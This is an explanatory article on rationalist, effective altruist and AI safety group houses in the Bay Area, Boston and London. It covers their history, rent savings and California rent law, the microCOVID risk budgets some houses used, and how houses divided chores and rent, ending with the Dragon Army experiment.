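# Rationalist and AI safety group houses in the Bay Area, Boston and London

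## What are these houses, and where have they existed?

A group house is a home shared by three or more unrelated adults who chose one another, usually with private bedrooms and common rooms. Since about 2010, people in the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities have rented such houses together, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area but also in Boston, New York, London and other cities. Many also serve as meeting places and guest houses. Nearly all public information about them comes from people who lived in them, organised them or objected to them.

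The rationalist community is a social movement concerned with better reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. According to *Rationalist community*, an encyclopedia article, it formed around a group of blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex), and first became prominent in the Bay Area. Its boundaries are blurry, and members argue about them. Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, overlaps with the rationalists in people and funding. AI safety is a field of research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It is not a social circle, though many of the people in it belong to one or both movements.

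"Rationalist house" and "EA house" are both loose terms. A reader who asked in 2013 what "rationalist house" meant was told it was a household of people from LessWrong or close to it. Jen Baik has started two houses that she calls "EA(ish)". She counts two of the four housemates in one, and two of the five in the other, as coming from outside EA.

The houses also vary widely in how much residents share besides an address. In *The EA case for an EA Group House*, Baik (2026) sorts houses on a scale with a baseline and four levels above it.

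| Level | Baik's name | What happens in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Cohabiting | Three or more people live in one home with common spaces |
| 1 | Friendly | Residents like to talk to each other in those spaces |
| 2 | Spending time | They join in with whatever is going on, such as a film or a video game, and share food |
| 3 | Intentionality | They start activities themselves, keep up rituals such as a monthly brunch, and send each other more than practical messages |
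| 4 | Schelling point hub | The house is a landmark for people in the wider community |

A Schelling point is a place or choice that people settle on without arranging it, because each expects the others to. At level 4, local people know to turn up at the house and travellers know to ask there for a bed. Baik thinks a distinctive name helps, and most of the houses described below have one. Her own house, The Celery, partly reached level 4. It put up more than ten travellers, but the group chat she had imagined for everyone within a mile never became as lively as she hoped. The scale is one organiser's rule of thumb, but it is useful because a house at the baseline is hard to tell from any other shared flat.

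### The Bay Area

The earliest houses are poorly documented. According to Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the first rationalist group house was Benton House. In 2013, a house in Oakland hosted the first international Effective Altruism summit. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, a 2025 New York Times report, describes that house as the live-in headquarters of Leverage Research, a start-up with deep ties to the rationalists.

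Group living became common partly because of housing costs. For *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*, Ruiz and You interviewed more than a dozen residents and leaders of shared houses around San Francisco in 2024. They pointed to very high rents and to the area's Victorian mansions, which have many bedrooms and large common spaces. Many of the rationalists' neighbours in the Bay Area lived in much the same way. Ruiz and You covered the whole local scene, from 20-person co-operatives with chore schedules to residencies for start-up founders, and they mention a shared spreadsheet that tracked 50 houses.

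The other reason is work. A 2022 newcomers' guide to Berkeley by ES and Vaidehi, two members of the East Bay EA group, listed the organisations nearby. Berkeley had Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which work on AI safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the university, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and the funder Open Philanthropy had offices in San Francisco. ES and Vaidehi attributed this concentration to "founders' effects", meaning that the early organisations happened to start there. A commenter objected that of the groups named, only CFAR had begun in the Bay, and that MIRI and the charity evaluator GiveWell had moved there to be near their funders. ES and Vaidehi accepted the correction. By 2022, someone who came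 to Berkeley for one of these jobs would find colleagues looking for housemates.

Most houses are of ordinary size. ES and Vaidehi gave the usual range as three to nine people, in houses or flats that often had rooms open for short or long stays. A Bay Area rationalist explaining the custom in an online discussion described three to five people in their twenties or early thirties, each with a private bedroom or one shared with a partner. Another Bay Area resident in the discussion found the custom as puzzling as outsiders did, having known plenty of self-described rationalists but only two who shared a home, with roommates chosen for reasons other than rationalism. Nobody in the discussion had a count, and accounts of how common the houses are vary considerably from person to person.

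According to the 2022 guide, two EA group houses in Berkeley, the Lodge and the Burrow, held monthly dinners that newcomers could attend. Other houses held informal parties and dinners, some posted on a Facebook page and some by invitation. In August 2022 the Lodge asked people to stop writing to it about housing because it was full of guests for several weeks.

The most ambitious plan of this kind was made in 2017 for Ward Street in Berkeley. About two years earlier, a rationalist had listed the people she especially wanted to live with and invited them to start a house, which became The Bailey. She described it affectionately as a place where someone was always ready to talk, about anything from gossip to AI, and where "the internal currency is confusing, and the whiteboards are many". But she really wanted something between a house and a village, where people who got on would have private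 homes grouped around a central place they could go to for company. They would also share services, such as one person mowing all the lawns or cooking for whoever was hungry.

By then four rationalist houses had ended up on Ward Street without a master plan. A single landlord offered four more houses for rent, three next to the existing cluster and one a few blocks away. These had 19 or 20 bedrooms in total, at quoted rents of about $3,100 to $5,500 a month per house. The Bailey's founder and the blog Slate Star Codex both advertised them, inviting community members and strangers who liked the idea to apply for a whole house or a single room. According to the blog's notice, the buildings were old, and some people had found the local community life-changingly good while others had found it disappointing and hard to get into. Both advertisements were written before the new tenants moved in,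 so they are good evidence of what the organisers intended but no evidence of how the neighbourhood turned out.

Finding a room in the Bay Area has long depended on knowing whom to ask. In the mid-2010s, one person looking for housemates listed 11 separate EA groups and websites and wrote to dozens of people, but still found the search much harder than it needed to be. Ten years later, Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape (2024), in *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025*, complained of an "entry problem". Many listed groups were dead, the last central index had vanished, and conversation had moved to private channels. For housing, they pointed to a Facebook group, the Bay Area EA/Rationality Housing Board, and a spreadsheet called EA Houses, but said that asking people in the area probably works best. A separate housing page, updated in 2025, helps strangers by offering a form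 for visitors to Berkeley. The page's writer passes each entry on to the managers of group houses there, who reply if they have space on those dates and still choose whom to accept.

### Boston

The best-documented house outside California is Citadel, in Somerville, next to Cambridge and Boston. Krakovna founded it as a graduate student, and later became an AI safety researcher at DeepMind and a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute. Her account begins with the mathematics camps of her school years in Canada, where people kept discussing problems after the lectures ended. She found the same atmosphere at a week-long rationality camp for adults, but lost it when everyone went home. The participants kept up video calls for about a year, but she found these too infrequent to change her habits.

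She then started going to LessWrong meetups in Boston, and visited the newly formed rationalist house in New York, then called Winterfell. It made her "ridiculously envious", because the people there saw each other every day, while she left her graduate-school bubble for a meetup once every few weeks. Back in Boston she proposed a house at a meetup, and a number of people put their names down. In the summer of 2013 they found a seven-bedroom flat in Somerville, and moved in at the start of September.

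Krakovna thought the layout helped bring residents together. The flat had two floors joined by a spiral staircase, and every bedroom opened near a large common area, so residents kept running into each other. She added structure by "decreeing" weekly rationality sessions. In the first week, enough people turned up for sessions on goal factoring (breaking an activity down into the aims it serves, to see if something else would serve them better), writing, strategic review and habit training. Residents later added a communal dinner before the sessions. The sessions usually started late, and she admitted elsewhere that the ones on goals often "devolve" into loosely related conversation.

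The residents also rewarded each other with shiny gems for helping with a task, starting an activity or doing something outside their comfort zone, such as trying a dance for the first time. Each person had a private stash to give from, and a resident could also take one gem a week from a house vault to award to somebody. The residents had first planned to use poker chips, but they chose gems because they felt like gifts rather than money. Guests sometimes got gems too. The residents also gave one another silly titles, kept a guest room for rationalists from out of town and ran prediction markets, in which people bet on whether something will happen.

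Krakovna wrote these posts within months of moving in and described herself as "somewhat overexcited and biased". The drawbacks she had noticed by then were late nights and too little reading. Her posts are a good source on what the residents did, but a weaker one on how living there affected them in the long run.

Citadel became a public venue less than a month after its residents moved in. *Meetup : Cambridge, MA Meetup* (2013) announced it as the new location for the Sunday LessWrong meetings from 29 September. Meetings began at two in the afternoon with unstructured talk, followed by a presentation of 30 to 60 minutes, discussion in smaller groups, and dinner at a nearby restaurant. By February 2014, according to *Meetup : Boston* (2014), the group met in a room at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on second and fourth Sundays and at the house on other Sundays. Hosting these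 public meetings puts Citadel at level 4 on Baik's scale.

Baron and Beal wrote in *EA Boston 2018 Year in Review* that Boston had held rationalist meetups since 2009, but that the community only became firmly established with Citadel. Besides the regular meetups, the house held a weekly productivity check-in called the Order of the Sphex and sessions on AI safety, machine learning and writing. A significant fraction of the people around it gave away a tenth of their income, avoided animal products for ethical reasons, or did both. Former members had joined DeepMind's safety team, CFAR and the team that rebuilt LessWrong. Baron and Beal do not claim that the house caused any of those careers, which would be hard to show because the house drew people already inclined toward such work.

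Citadel ended in late 2016 or 2017, though Krakovna had seen "no obvious reason for it to end". Public accounts disagree about how it happened. In an online discussion a few years later, one person wrote that Citadel had been evicted. Another disputed this, saying the residents had negotiated an early end to the lease so that the landlord could make repairs. The last person to reply said that this was not their understanding of what happened. Baron and Beal give the year as 2017 and call the house a victim of "bureaucratic crossfire" between the landlord and the municipal housing authorities, which would fit either version.

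The meetups did not last long after the loss of the building. A smaller house, Sunshine Regiment Treefort, followed and lasted a year, and a third attempt failed. When Baron and Beal wrote their review, the community that had centred on Citadel no longer existed, while the city's EA groups, which met at universities and in a member's home, were growing.

Shared houses did come back to the area in some form, though they are much less well documented than Citadel. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a local described a group house in Cambridge that ran LessWrong meetups. In 2022, two organisers were recruiting for EA group houses in Boston, timed to the opening of a new EA office there. *EA Halloween Mosaic House*, an undated invitation, offers students and working people from Cambridge and Boston, including newcomers, a vegan dinner, games and moral dilemmas.

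### London

London's rationalists tried to set up group houses at almost the same time as Boston's. In August 2013, members of the city's LessWrong meetup posted *Rationalist households*, which asked for advice and for the names of people who were interested. They were considering one or more houses, perhaps with a room for visitors that they could let to travellers when it was free. Several readers said they were interested, including a programmer in New Zealand who did not yet have the savings or the job needed to move. Others sent long, sensible advice on running a household.

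No house came of it. When someone later asked about progress, the organiser replied that the plan had been stalled for a while, partly because they had left London for university a month after the post. The organiser had never intended to move in permanently, and suggested that somebody who lived in London all year should take over. Batty, who had watched the group's email discussion, said the plan "never got anywhere" because people spent so long arguing over how to handle housework and settle disputes. The two explanations are compatible, since the arguments could continue for as long as nobody was ready to sign a lease.

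London's effective altruists did manage to set up shared houses, according to Batty's comments on *EA housemates*, a post from the mid-2010s. He asked in their Facebook group whether anyone wanted to share a house, and so many did that they ended up with two. They agreed on the areas where they wanted to live and began looking. The post itself mentions several EA houses each in Basel, the Bay Area, London, Oxford and Vancouver. Neither the post nor Batty's account gives the names or sizes of the London houses, or how long they lasted.

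After that the public record for London is very thin. In May 2026 a commenter on Baik's post directed Londoners to a map of where effective altruists live, which shows that people there still want to be near each other but not who lives together. The city's best-known shared space in this field is an office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who run it, list desks available around the clock, meeting rooms, phone booths, lunches and dinners. They call long-term members "residents", but these members rent desks and sleep elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* records a grant of £640,000 over two years for LISA, which it describes as a coworking space.

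There is slightly more evidence about houses elsewhere in Britain. A contributor to the 2013 thread had just spent six weeks in one of several houses near Oxford that the Centre for Effective Altruism kept for its interns, and found it like a normal house with a lot more philosophy. A backer of a rationalist house in Manchester reported, in a comment on *The Craft and the Community*, that it failed after residents left owing rent and bills. Colbourn's *Pause House, Blackpool* offers free lodging and vegan food, three and a half hours from London, to people who spend at least 20 hours a week campaigning for a pause in AI development. Colbourn decides who comes and on what terms, so the house is closer to a sponsored residence than to a group house.

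### Houses of AI safety researchers

Most of these houses were for rationalists or effective altruists in general. Some residents worked on AI safety, but many did not. Far less is public about houses made up mainly of AI safety researchers.

The clearest description of one of these houses is an advertisement, *Rooms Available in Downtown Berkeley Group House*, which Arjun Panickssery posted in April 2023. It briefly describes a six-bedroom house ten minutes' walk from the university, where each room had a queen bed and a wide, adjustable-height desk. The housemates included effective altruists working at OpenAI, CHAI and elsewhere, and some interns staying for the summer. The advertisement does not specify which of them worked on safety, what they did together or how the house was run. The EA Forum's *Community housing* topic page lists it alongside posts about a housing chat group, summer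 rooms in Berkeley and a planned co-living space in Berlin. Most of these posts are about finding or planning a house rather than living in one.

In Berkeley, the two kinds of house are hard to tell apart. ES and Vaidehi wrote in 2022 that most of the senior or deeply involved members of the EA community there worked on AI safety, so a house that recruited from that community could easily fill up with researchers even if nobody planned it. Outsiders hear little because most AI safety events in the Bay Area are not advertised publicly, as Philippon and colleagues warn newcomers, and rooms mostly go by word of mouth.

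Houses for AI entrepreneurs are a separate category and are publicised much more openly. Ruiz and You describe Solaris, a group of neighbouring apartments in San Francisco for ambitious people working on AI, and HF0, which houses start-up founders for three months in a former archbishop's mansion. Both are meant for people building companies. Solaris has advertised a meal service to prospective residents, and the organisers of another house, Longevity Castle, promise infrared saunas.

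## Do they save money and help residents work together?

### Rent

A room in a group house costs far less than a flat of one's own. The 2017 advertisements for Ward Street in Berkeley offered five bedrooms for about $5,500 a month, four for about $4,200 and three for about $3,100, or roughly $1,030 to $1,100 a room. *Market Medians* (Bursell and Fabish, 2020), a set of tables for the city's rent board, gives the median rent for a one-bedroom flat newly let in 2017 as $2,027. A room on Ward Street therefore cost slightly more than half as much, a saving of $11,000 to $12,000 a year.

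This comparison overstates the savings from group houses, because someone who can't afford to live alone can also share an ordinary flat with a friend or two. The table below divides each rent by the number of bedrooms. The 2025 figures come from *Market Medians* (Williams and Eberhart, 2026), a later report for the same board. The Berkeley Rent Board is reviewing some of the 2025 data for accuracy, according to its *Data & Reports* page.

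| Bedrooms | Berkeley median per bedroom, 2017 | Ward Street offer per bedroom, 2017 | Berkeley median per bedroom, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $2,027 | – | $2,280 |
| Two | $1,400 | – | $1,535 |
| Three | $1,300 | $1,033 | $1,365 |
| Four | – | $1,050 | $1,420 |
| Five | – | $1,100 | $1,400 |

People in the Bay Area share homes to save on rent, but nearly all the saving comes from the first one or two housemates, so it doesn't explain why some people want six. In 2025, moving from a one-bedroom flat to half of a two-bedroom one saved about $745 a month, and moving to a third of a three-bedroom one saved another $170. Homes with four or five bedrooms were no cheaper per room than homes with three. The Ward Street houses were cheaper than the median, but they were old. Large homes are also hard to find. Only 91 of the 3,991 new tenancies in Berkeley in 2025 were for homes with four or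 more bedrooms.

Bigger houses may save on other things. Krakovna wrote that economies of scale "start to kick in" with six people. Citadel's residents divided the chores and had a weekly cleaning service, and she found that the household ran very smoothly. She gave no figures for the costs or savings.

Residents can also save money by keeping a house going for a long time. Sam Anschell, commenting in May 2026 on Baik's guide to starting a house, described a four-bedroom flat in his San Francisco building. A group moved in in 2022, when the flat was listed at $6,500 a month. After they left in 2025, the landlord let it again for $9,000, 38% more. The rent on Anschell's own flat in the building rose by only about 2% over four years. He argued that the group should have replaced its members one at a time, adding friends to the lease without emptying the flat. By his calculation, this would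 have saved $28,440 a year, or $7,110 per resident, "in perpetuity".

California law only partly supports the plan. Under the Costa-Hawkins Act of 1995, a landlord can set any rent for a new tenancy. Once all the original occupants have moved out, the landlord can also raise the rent without limit for subtenants who arrived later. This increase does not apply while at least one original occupant lawfully remains, under an exception quoted in *Colonial Manor, Inc. v. Reyes* (2026), a decision of the Los Angeles County Superior Court Appellate Division. The opinion also describes a San Francisco case in which a couple rented a flat with their 13-year-old son. When the parents moved out ten years later and he stayed, the landlord could not double the rent, because the son was also an original occupant. So a house of four can replace three of its founders and keep the old rent, but may lose that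 rent when the fourth leaves.

According to the San Francisco Rent Board's *Rent Increases Under Section 6.14 And Costa-Hawkins*, the state act does not allow this increase for a co-tenant, meaning someone who has an agreement with the landlord or whose rent the landlord has accepted. Anschell's plan would make the newcomers co-tenants by putting them on the lease. But a local rule allows the increase for co-tenants too if the landlord gave each of them written notice in time, generally within 60 days of learning that they had moved in. A landlord who stands to gain $28,440 a year has a good reason to send that notice. "In perpetuity" is therefore accurate only if the landlord forgets to send it or agrees to give up the increase.

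Berkeley follows the same basic rule. The Berkeley Rent Board's *Subletting & Replacing Roommates* explains that a landlord can set a new rent once all the original occupants have left. The landlord may lose that right by continuing to accept rent after written notice that the last of them has gone, unless the tenants hid the departure. Founders can't profit from newcomers' rent, because a main tenant may charge a newcomer only in proportion to the space they occupy.

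California's statewide rent cap also doesn't explain Anschell's 2%, although he attributed it to the state limiting increases to a modest cost-of-living rate. The California Legislature set the cap at 5% plus inflation, up to 10% a year, which would have allowed a rise of more than 20% over four years. San Francisco has its own rent control, and landlords there can "bank" annual increases and impose them later, according to the San Francisco Tenants Union's *Rent Control*. The rent in his building may be low partly because the landlord has postponed increases.

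An old lease saves money only if market rents have risen since the tenants signed it. Williams and Eberhart report a median rent of $3,645 a month for four-bedroom homes in Berkeley whose tenants moved in between 2011 and 2015, against $5,678 for new tenants in 2025. Split among four residents, the difference saves each about $510 a month. For tenancies that began between 2016 and 2020, each saves only about $70 a month.

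### Is an expensive city worth the price?

People can save money by sharing a house in an expensive city, but they could also move somewhere cheaper. Slate Star Codex's *Practically-A-Book Review*, about a low-cost hotel for effective altruists in the English seaside town of Blackpool, argues that people could do most of the relevant research online from anywhere. Established charities accept San Francisco's prices for access to funders, but those prices are a problem for small independent groups. The reviewer joked that the movement's only attempt at finding a solution had been testing how many people would fit in one Berkeley house.

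People usually defend hubs by arguing that rent is small compared with the value of the work. In an online discussion about building a cheaper hub, one commenter supposed that a person's work is worth ten times their salary, and that living in San Francisco makes it 10% more valuable because funders and AI companies are nearby. He thought costs elsewhere would then have to be about 90% lower to make moving worthwhile.

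Suppose the salary is $100,000 and the work is worth $1 million a year outside the hub. The hub adds $100,000, as much as the whole salary. If only one person can do the job, no realistic saving on rent can make up for losing that $100,000.

The result changes if money is limited and there are plenty of good people to hire. A funder with $1 million can pay ten people in the hub, who together produce $11 million worth of work. If salaries are 9% lower elsewhere, the same money pays for 11 people, who also produce $11 million worth, so a larger saving favours the cheaper place. The commenter's argument therefore applies to an organisation that has money but can't find the right people, not to one that turns away good applicants for lack of funds.

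Both calculations rely on the 10% figure, which the commenter made up for the sake of argument. An EA Forum post, *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas*, disputes this part, arguing that most people overestimate how much they gain from living in a hub. It recommends cheaper places especially to people who already have strong networks, have or want children, or earn low to moderate salaries. They can still visit hubs for conferences or when looking for work. A commenter on the post objected that few people have a job they can do from anywhere, and advised AI safety researchers to live in Berkeley or London. Another defender of hubs conceded that the case for living in one often fails in fields with low, capped salaries.

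The objection about networks seems right to me as far as it goes, since a hub helps most with meeting people.

Newcomers have more to gain from a group house than people who already know the field, because they can get a first set of acquaintances as well as a cheaper room.

### Working together

Baik gives the most specific public account of what living in such a house led to. One of her housemates at The Celery worked at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and sometimes talked in the kitchen about his work. After *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, came out, he regularly urged her to read it. She became convinced that AI safety mattered and badgered him with her "novice questions". Another housemate was taking part in an accelerator, a programme that supports new organisations, and introduced her to the people running it. She then did unpaid general support work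 for them and their start-ups during a sabbatical.

Baik also thought that having overnight guests led to steadier connections than meeting people once at an event, and she learned about the guests' work in other parts of EA. She says people in the house seldom talked about EA, partly because some residents had no connection with it. A commenter called Mjreard suspected that outsiders instead increase such talk, because they ask more questions and residents have to explain more. Mjreard lived with only rationalists and found that such topics came up relatively rarely. Baik's experience fits this idea quite well, since she was the novice asking the questions.

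Her post argues for starting houses, so she had reason to pick good outcomes, and the ones she gives are modest: a change of mind, some unpaid work and a wider circle of acquaintances. Krakovna makes similar claims for Citadel. After moving in, she began writing and analysing her goals regularly, gave presentations at meetups and stopped being a silent reader of LessWrong.

Krakovna also cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, but her posts about Citadel don't connect the institute to the house. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) doesn't connect them either. CSER is a Cambridge University research centre whose founder, Jaan Tallinn, was one of the institute's five founding members. The institute launched in May 2014, less than nine months after Krakovna moved in, but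 the timing alone isn't evidence that the house played a part.

Research on scientists suggests that working near each other can lead people to collaborate. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), the economist Christian Catalini studied a Paris campus where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move, which limited their choice of neighbours. Laboratories that ended up in the same place became about 3.5 times as likely to do research together. Housemates, however, choose each other, so two who start a project together might have done so even if they lived apart.

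The clearest case of housemates making something together is the microCOVID calculator, an online tool that estimates the risk of catching COVID-19 from a given activity. The microCOVID Project's *Introduction* credits the original version to members and friends of Ibasho, a communal house in San Francisco. Benjamin Shaya, a Google engineer who worked on the calculator, said in IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science* that six people lived in the house, including a doctor and an AI safety researcher. The researcher and a software engineer spent two months studying the evidence, and the doctor wanted something to show her patients. Shaya was staying at the house the week before the planned launch and decided to help when he saw everyone working on their laptops.

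The calculator went public at the end of August 2020 and had about 1,400 visitors a day at the time of the interview. The house contributed a shared problem, people with different skills, and a guest who turned out to be useful.

### Sharing out the risk of COVID-19

Living together created the problem, because anyone who went out could infect everyone else. Each resident therefore had a stake in what the others did. According to Shaya, Ibasho's residents spent about four months negotiating over everything. They wrote rules, then people asked for exceptions to see a dentist, get a haircut or go on a date. Other group houses copied the agreement, and when Shaya looked into joining some of them, they showed him Ibasho's document.

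The calculator replaced these negotiations with a budget. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. The residents accepted a 1% chance per year, which is 10,000 microCOVIDs, or 192 a week. The microCOVID Project's *Q&A* justifies the 1% by comparing it with driving. It estimates that about 12% of infections cause symptoms lasting over four months, so a 1% chance of infection means about a 0.12% chance of lasting harm. A year of average American driving carries a risk of about 0.11%. Shaya called the risk tolerance one of the most contentious numbers in the project.

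In a shared house, each person's own activities have to add up to less than 192 microCOVIDs a week, because they also take on some of their housemates' risk. The microCOVID Project's *microCOVID Risk Tracker* describes a house of seven that gave each resident 68 a week. The project's formula divides the 192 by 1 plus the household transmission rate times the number of other residents. Dividing by seven would give each resident only 27, because it would assume that an infected resident always infects everyone else.

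In the later version of the project's white paper, that rate is 40%. For seven people, this gives 192 ÷ (1 + 0.4 × 6), or about 56 each. A rate of 30% gives 192 ÷ 2.8, or just over 68, so the house probably used a lower estimate, though there isn't one in the post. If the true rate was 40%, residents who each used 68 a week had about a 1.2% chance of infection per year instead of 1%.

Either way, living with six others meant that each resident could have roughly two-thirds less outside contact than they could have had alone at the same level of risk. In return, they no longer needed permission. Before adopting the budget, the house required a group decision for anything except masked, distanced meetings outdoors. One resident wanted to see a partner and another a bodyworker, and each had to ask the others to accept the risk. The post's writer reports that stress over COVID in the house fell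 "dramatically" once people could use their own budgets as they liked. The writer also helped develop the tracker and was announcing a new version, so the post is an advertisement as well as a satisfied user's account.

At Event Horizon, another rationalist group house, residents paid the house $1 for every microCOVID they took on, for six to nine months. Someone using 68 microCOVIDs a week would have paid $68. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge meant to make people take account of the harm they may cause others. Unlike a fixed budget, it let residents take more risk if it was worth the money to them.

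A critic in an online discussion pointed out that $1 per microCOVID values one infection at $1 million, and thought this far too high. He assumed a house of 15 in which one case led to about ten infections. His estimate had three parts:

- $20,000 for deaths, from a 0.02% fatality rate, ten infections and $10 million per life
- $49,600 for two weeks of lost work and wellbeing for ten people
- $15,000 for isolating all 15 residents

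The total was $84,600, without long COVID. He admitted that including it could raise the figure radically.

A former resident replied that the house had about eight people and expected an infected person to infect two or three others. That should have lowered the estimate, but the residents feared long COVID and valued their time much more highly, including the good their work did for other people. The former resident thought they would have paid $84,600 to prevent one infection and considered it cheap.

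According to another explanation in the thread, the $1 million came from valuing a life at $50 million and counting long COVID as being as bad as the risk of death, which gives about $200,000 per person, or $1 million for five people. Those numbers imply a fatality rate of 0.2%, ten times the critic's. The microCOVID white paper gives 0.1% to 0.2% for people under 40, so the residents' rate was at the top of a range that others in their circle also used. With the critic's rate, the same method gives $100,000 for five people, close to his own total. The disagreement was therefore largely about how deadly the disease was for people their age, as well as about what a life is worth.

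They also disagreed about whether money could replace a resident's work. The critic noted that $15,000 would hire a good software engineer for a month. The other side replied that it was hard to hire someone with the vision and contacts to work independently. The same assumption, that people are scarcer than money, makes an expensive hub look worthwhile.

Few houses seem to have adopted a charge. One participant in a related discussion guessed that 10% to 20% had, but another thought it was fewer and knew of only one to three. The second participant thought this was because many residents were too tired of negotiating about COVID to try anything new by the time the calculator came out. A third house that did charge made an exception for essential trips, such as collecting prescriptions.

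## How are the houses run, and why do they end?

Most house rules deal with everyday matters such as rent, dirty bathrooms and guests. In 2013, people who had lived in shared houses gave the London organisers lengthy advice on these matters in *Rationalist households*.

### Chores, meetings and money

The longest reply came from someone who said they had a lot of experience but not much theory. They wrote that up to three people can share a home without much organisation, but that coordination gets hard with more. Arguments, especially long ones, tend to start when people have agreed to one thing but think another would be fair, so the adviser recommended writing down every official agreement and setting a date to renegotiate it. A resident who resents the arrangement can then reopen it on that date without starting a quarrel.

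In this adviser's experience, most disputes between otherwise civilised housemates were about cleanliness, and hiring a cleaner prevented much of the resentment. Another reader had shared a bathroom with a friend who noticed dirt long before he did. The friend would lose patience and clean it first, so the reader never did. The reader thought he might have done his share with Beeminder, an online service that charges people when they miss a goal. The adviser replied that housemates would struggle to agree on such a scheme, and that a cleaner makes it unnecessary.

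One person said a chore wheel could work for up to about 12 people if anyone could ask anyone else to help with a job. Another had helped write a web app that let housemates trade chores in a market, and said their house had used it for about seven months "to great effect".

Several people recommended regular meetings. One suggested holding them monthly, and another at least fortnightly. People keep quiet about small annoyances when raising them feels like an attack, and a meeting gives them a time when everyone expects complaints. More recent houses have been more relaxed about meetings. Baik writes that The Celery met once every few months, when there was something to discuss, and that her other house, Bread House, decided not to have meetings. Bread House's founders could more easily do without them because they had settled their requirements before looking for a home.

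The London advisers recommended keeping payments between housemates to a minimum and tracking debts with software. One also argued that every house needs a "hero" who collects the rent, pays the bills, finds a cleaner and makes sure meetings happen, and that this person should pay less rent in return. A second person had never needed a manager, and a third would have given the job to whoever paid the most rent, since that person had the most at stake.

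The first adviser mainly argued that people rely too much on friendship to make a household work. Some of the adviser's best domestic relationships had been with near strangers, because nobody had to prove they were a good friend. Another reader recommended Jo Freeman's essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, written for feminist groups in the early 1970s. The reader took from it that clever people often assume they all have the same goals, and so see no need for a formal way to make decisions or remove a member.

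The Londoners might have got past their arguments about housework if they had set a date to renegotiate the rules, because they could have moved in with imperfect rules and changed them later.

### Dividing the rent

Milvia House in Berkeley used a spreadsheet to divide the rent, because an equal split is unfair if one bedroom is twice the size of another, and a split by bedroom is unfair if a couple shares one. According to a contributor to *Rationalist households*, the spreadsheet accounted for each room's floor area and number of occupants, the share of the total rent that paid for common space, and any special adjustments.

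Suppose four people share a house that costs $4,000 a month, and they decide that 40% of this, or $1,600, pays for the kitchen and other common rooms. Each person pays $400 of that. They split the other $2,400 by bedroom size, which comes to $5 a square foot for 480 square feet of bedrooms.

| Room | Floor area | Residents | Bedroom | Common space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120 sq ft | 1 | $600 | $400 | $1,000 |
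| Medium | 160 sq ft | 1 | $800 | $400 | $1,200 |
| Large | 200 sq ft | 2 | $1,000 | $800 | $1,800 |

The couple in the large room pay $900 each. If the person in the small room gets $60 off for collecting the rent, the other three pay $20 more each. Residents can also bid for a room, and whoever offers the largest extra payment gets it.

The residents have to agree on the 40%, and it is the number most likely to cause an argument. The spreadsheet shows the effect of each choice. At 0%, the residents would pay only for their bedrooms, and the couple would owe about $833 each. At 100%, everyone would pay $1,000 regardless of their room.

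### Replacing people who leave

These arrangements also have to keep working when housemates change. In a comment on Baik's guide in May 2026, Spencer R. Ericson advised founders to sign a contract, ideally notarised, setting out whether each tenant pays the landlord directly or one tenant collects the money, the rules on subletting, and who has to fill a bedroom when its occupant leaves.

Ericson put most emphasis on what happens after the first lease period ends. Founders could remain responsible for their old bedrooms indefinitely, the founder who stays longest could take over responsibility for the whole house, or each newcomer could find the next occupant of their own room. Ericson warned especially against assuming that people who all intend to keep the house going mean the same thing by that.

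Without such a contract, the last founder may pay for empty rooms that the others no longer feel responsible for. Anschell's plan to keep the old rent by replacing residents one at a time also depends on somebody doing this work. Setting up a house can be awkward for the same reason. A group in another city told the Londoners that its members' leases ended in different months, so some needed to move at once while others could not move for about a year.

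### Dragon Army

The best-documented attempt to run a house very differently was Dragon Army, in Berkeley. Duncan Sabien, then curriculum director at CFAR, proposed it in 2017 and ran it for six months, from that autumn to the following spring. He took the name from *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about children at a military school.

He thought the 20 or 30 existing rationalist houses let their residents do as they liked and had produced few impressive results. Residents who achieved something mostly did so through their jobs, and many people were lonely even in a full house. He wanted a house whose residents would improve themselves and take on projects that needed ten or more people to work together reliably for months. He aimed for results at least three times as good as those of other houses.

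Under his draft charter, he would be commander, a first officer would build agreement on standards, and the residents would otherwise have equal power. Each would have to give the house about 90 hours a month for exercise, meals, study, chores and projects, and the commander could decide alone how they spent about 15 of those hours. He argued that the house needed someone who could make such decisions because the likely residents had failed to find a time of day when they could all exercise, although each was willing to make sacrifices.

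The proposal caused a long and sometimes vicious argument. Readers on LessWrong mostly offered constructive criticism, while many on Tumblr reacted with horror. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex called the house a very bad idea at one point and later became less worried. He thought the two sides differed in how much abuse they had learned to expect. In his view, people from trusting circles hear a demand for safeguards as an accusation, while people who have seen a lot of abuse take a refusal to provide them as a warning sign.

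Some of the criticism was about the draft's rules for leaving. Anyone who left early had to keep paying until they found an acceptable replacement or the house had turned down three plausible candidates. One critic pointed out that someone the commander expelled could lose their home and friends and still owe rent. The same critic thought the other housemates probably couldn't make that person leave if they were on the lease.

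A commenter who had lived under semi-authoritarian rules described how the house could harm people even if everyone meant well. A resident who depended on the house to organise their life might feel guilty about breaking rules and hide it. If someone who got on better with the commander hurt them, they might not complain until it was too late to repair the relationship. The time the house demanded would also leave them less time for the outside friends they would need if they left. Duncan called the comment outstanding and suggested remedies such as anonymous feedback and a right to halt a discussion until the others had understood the complaint.

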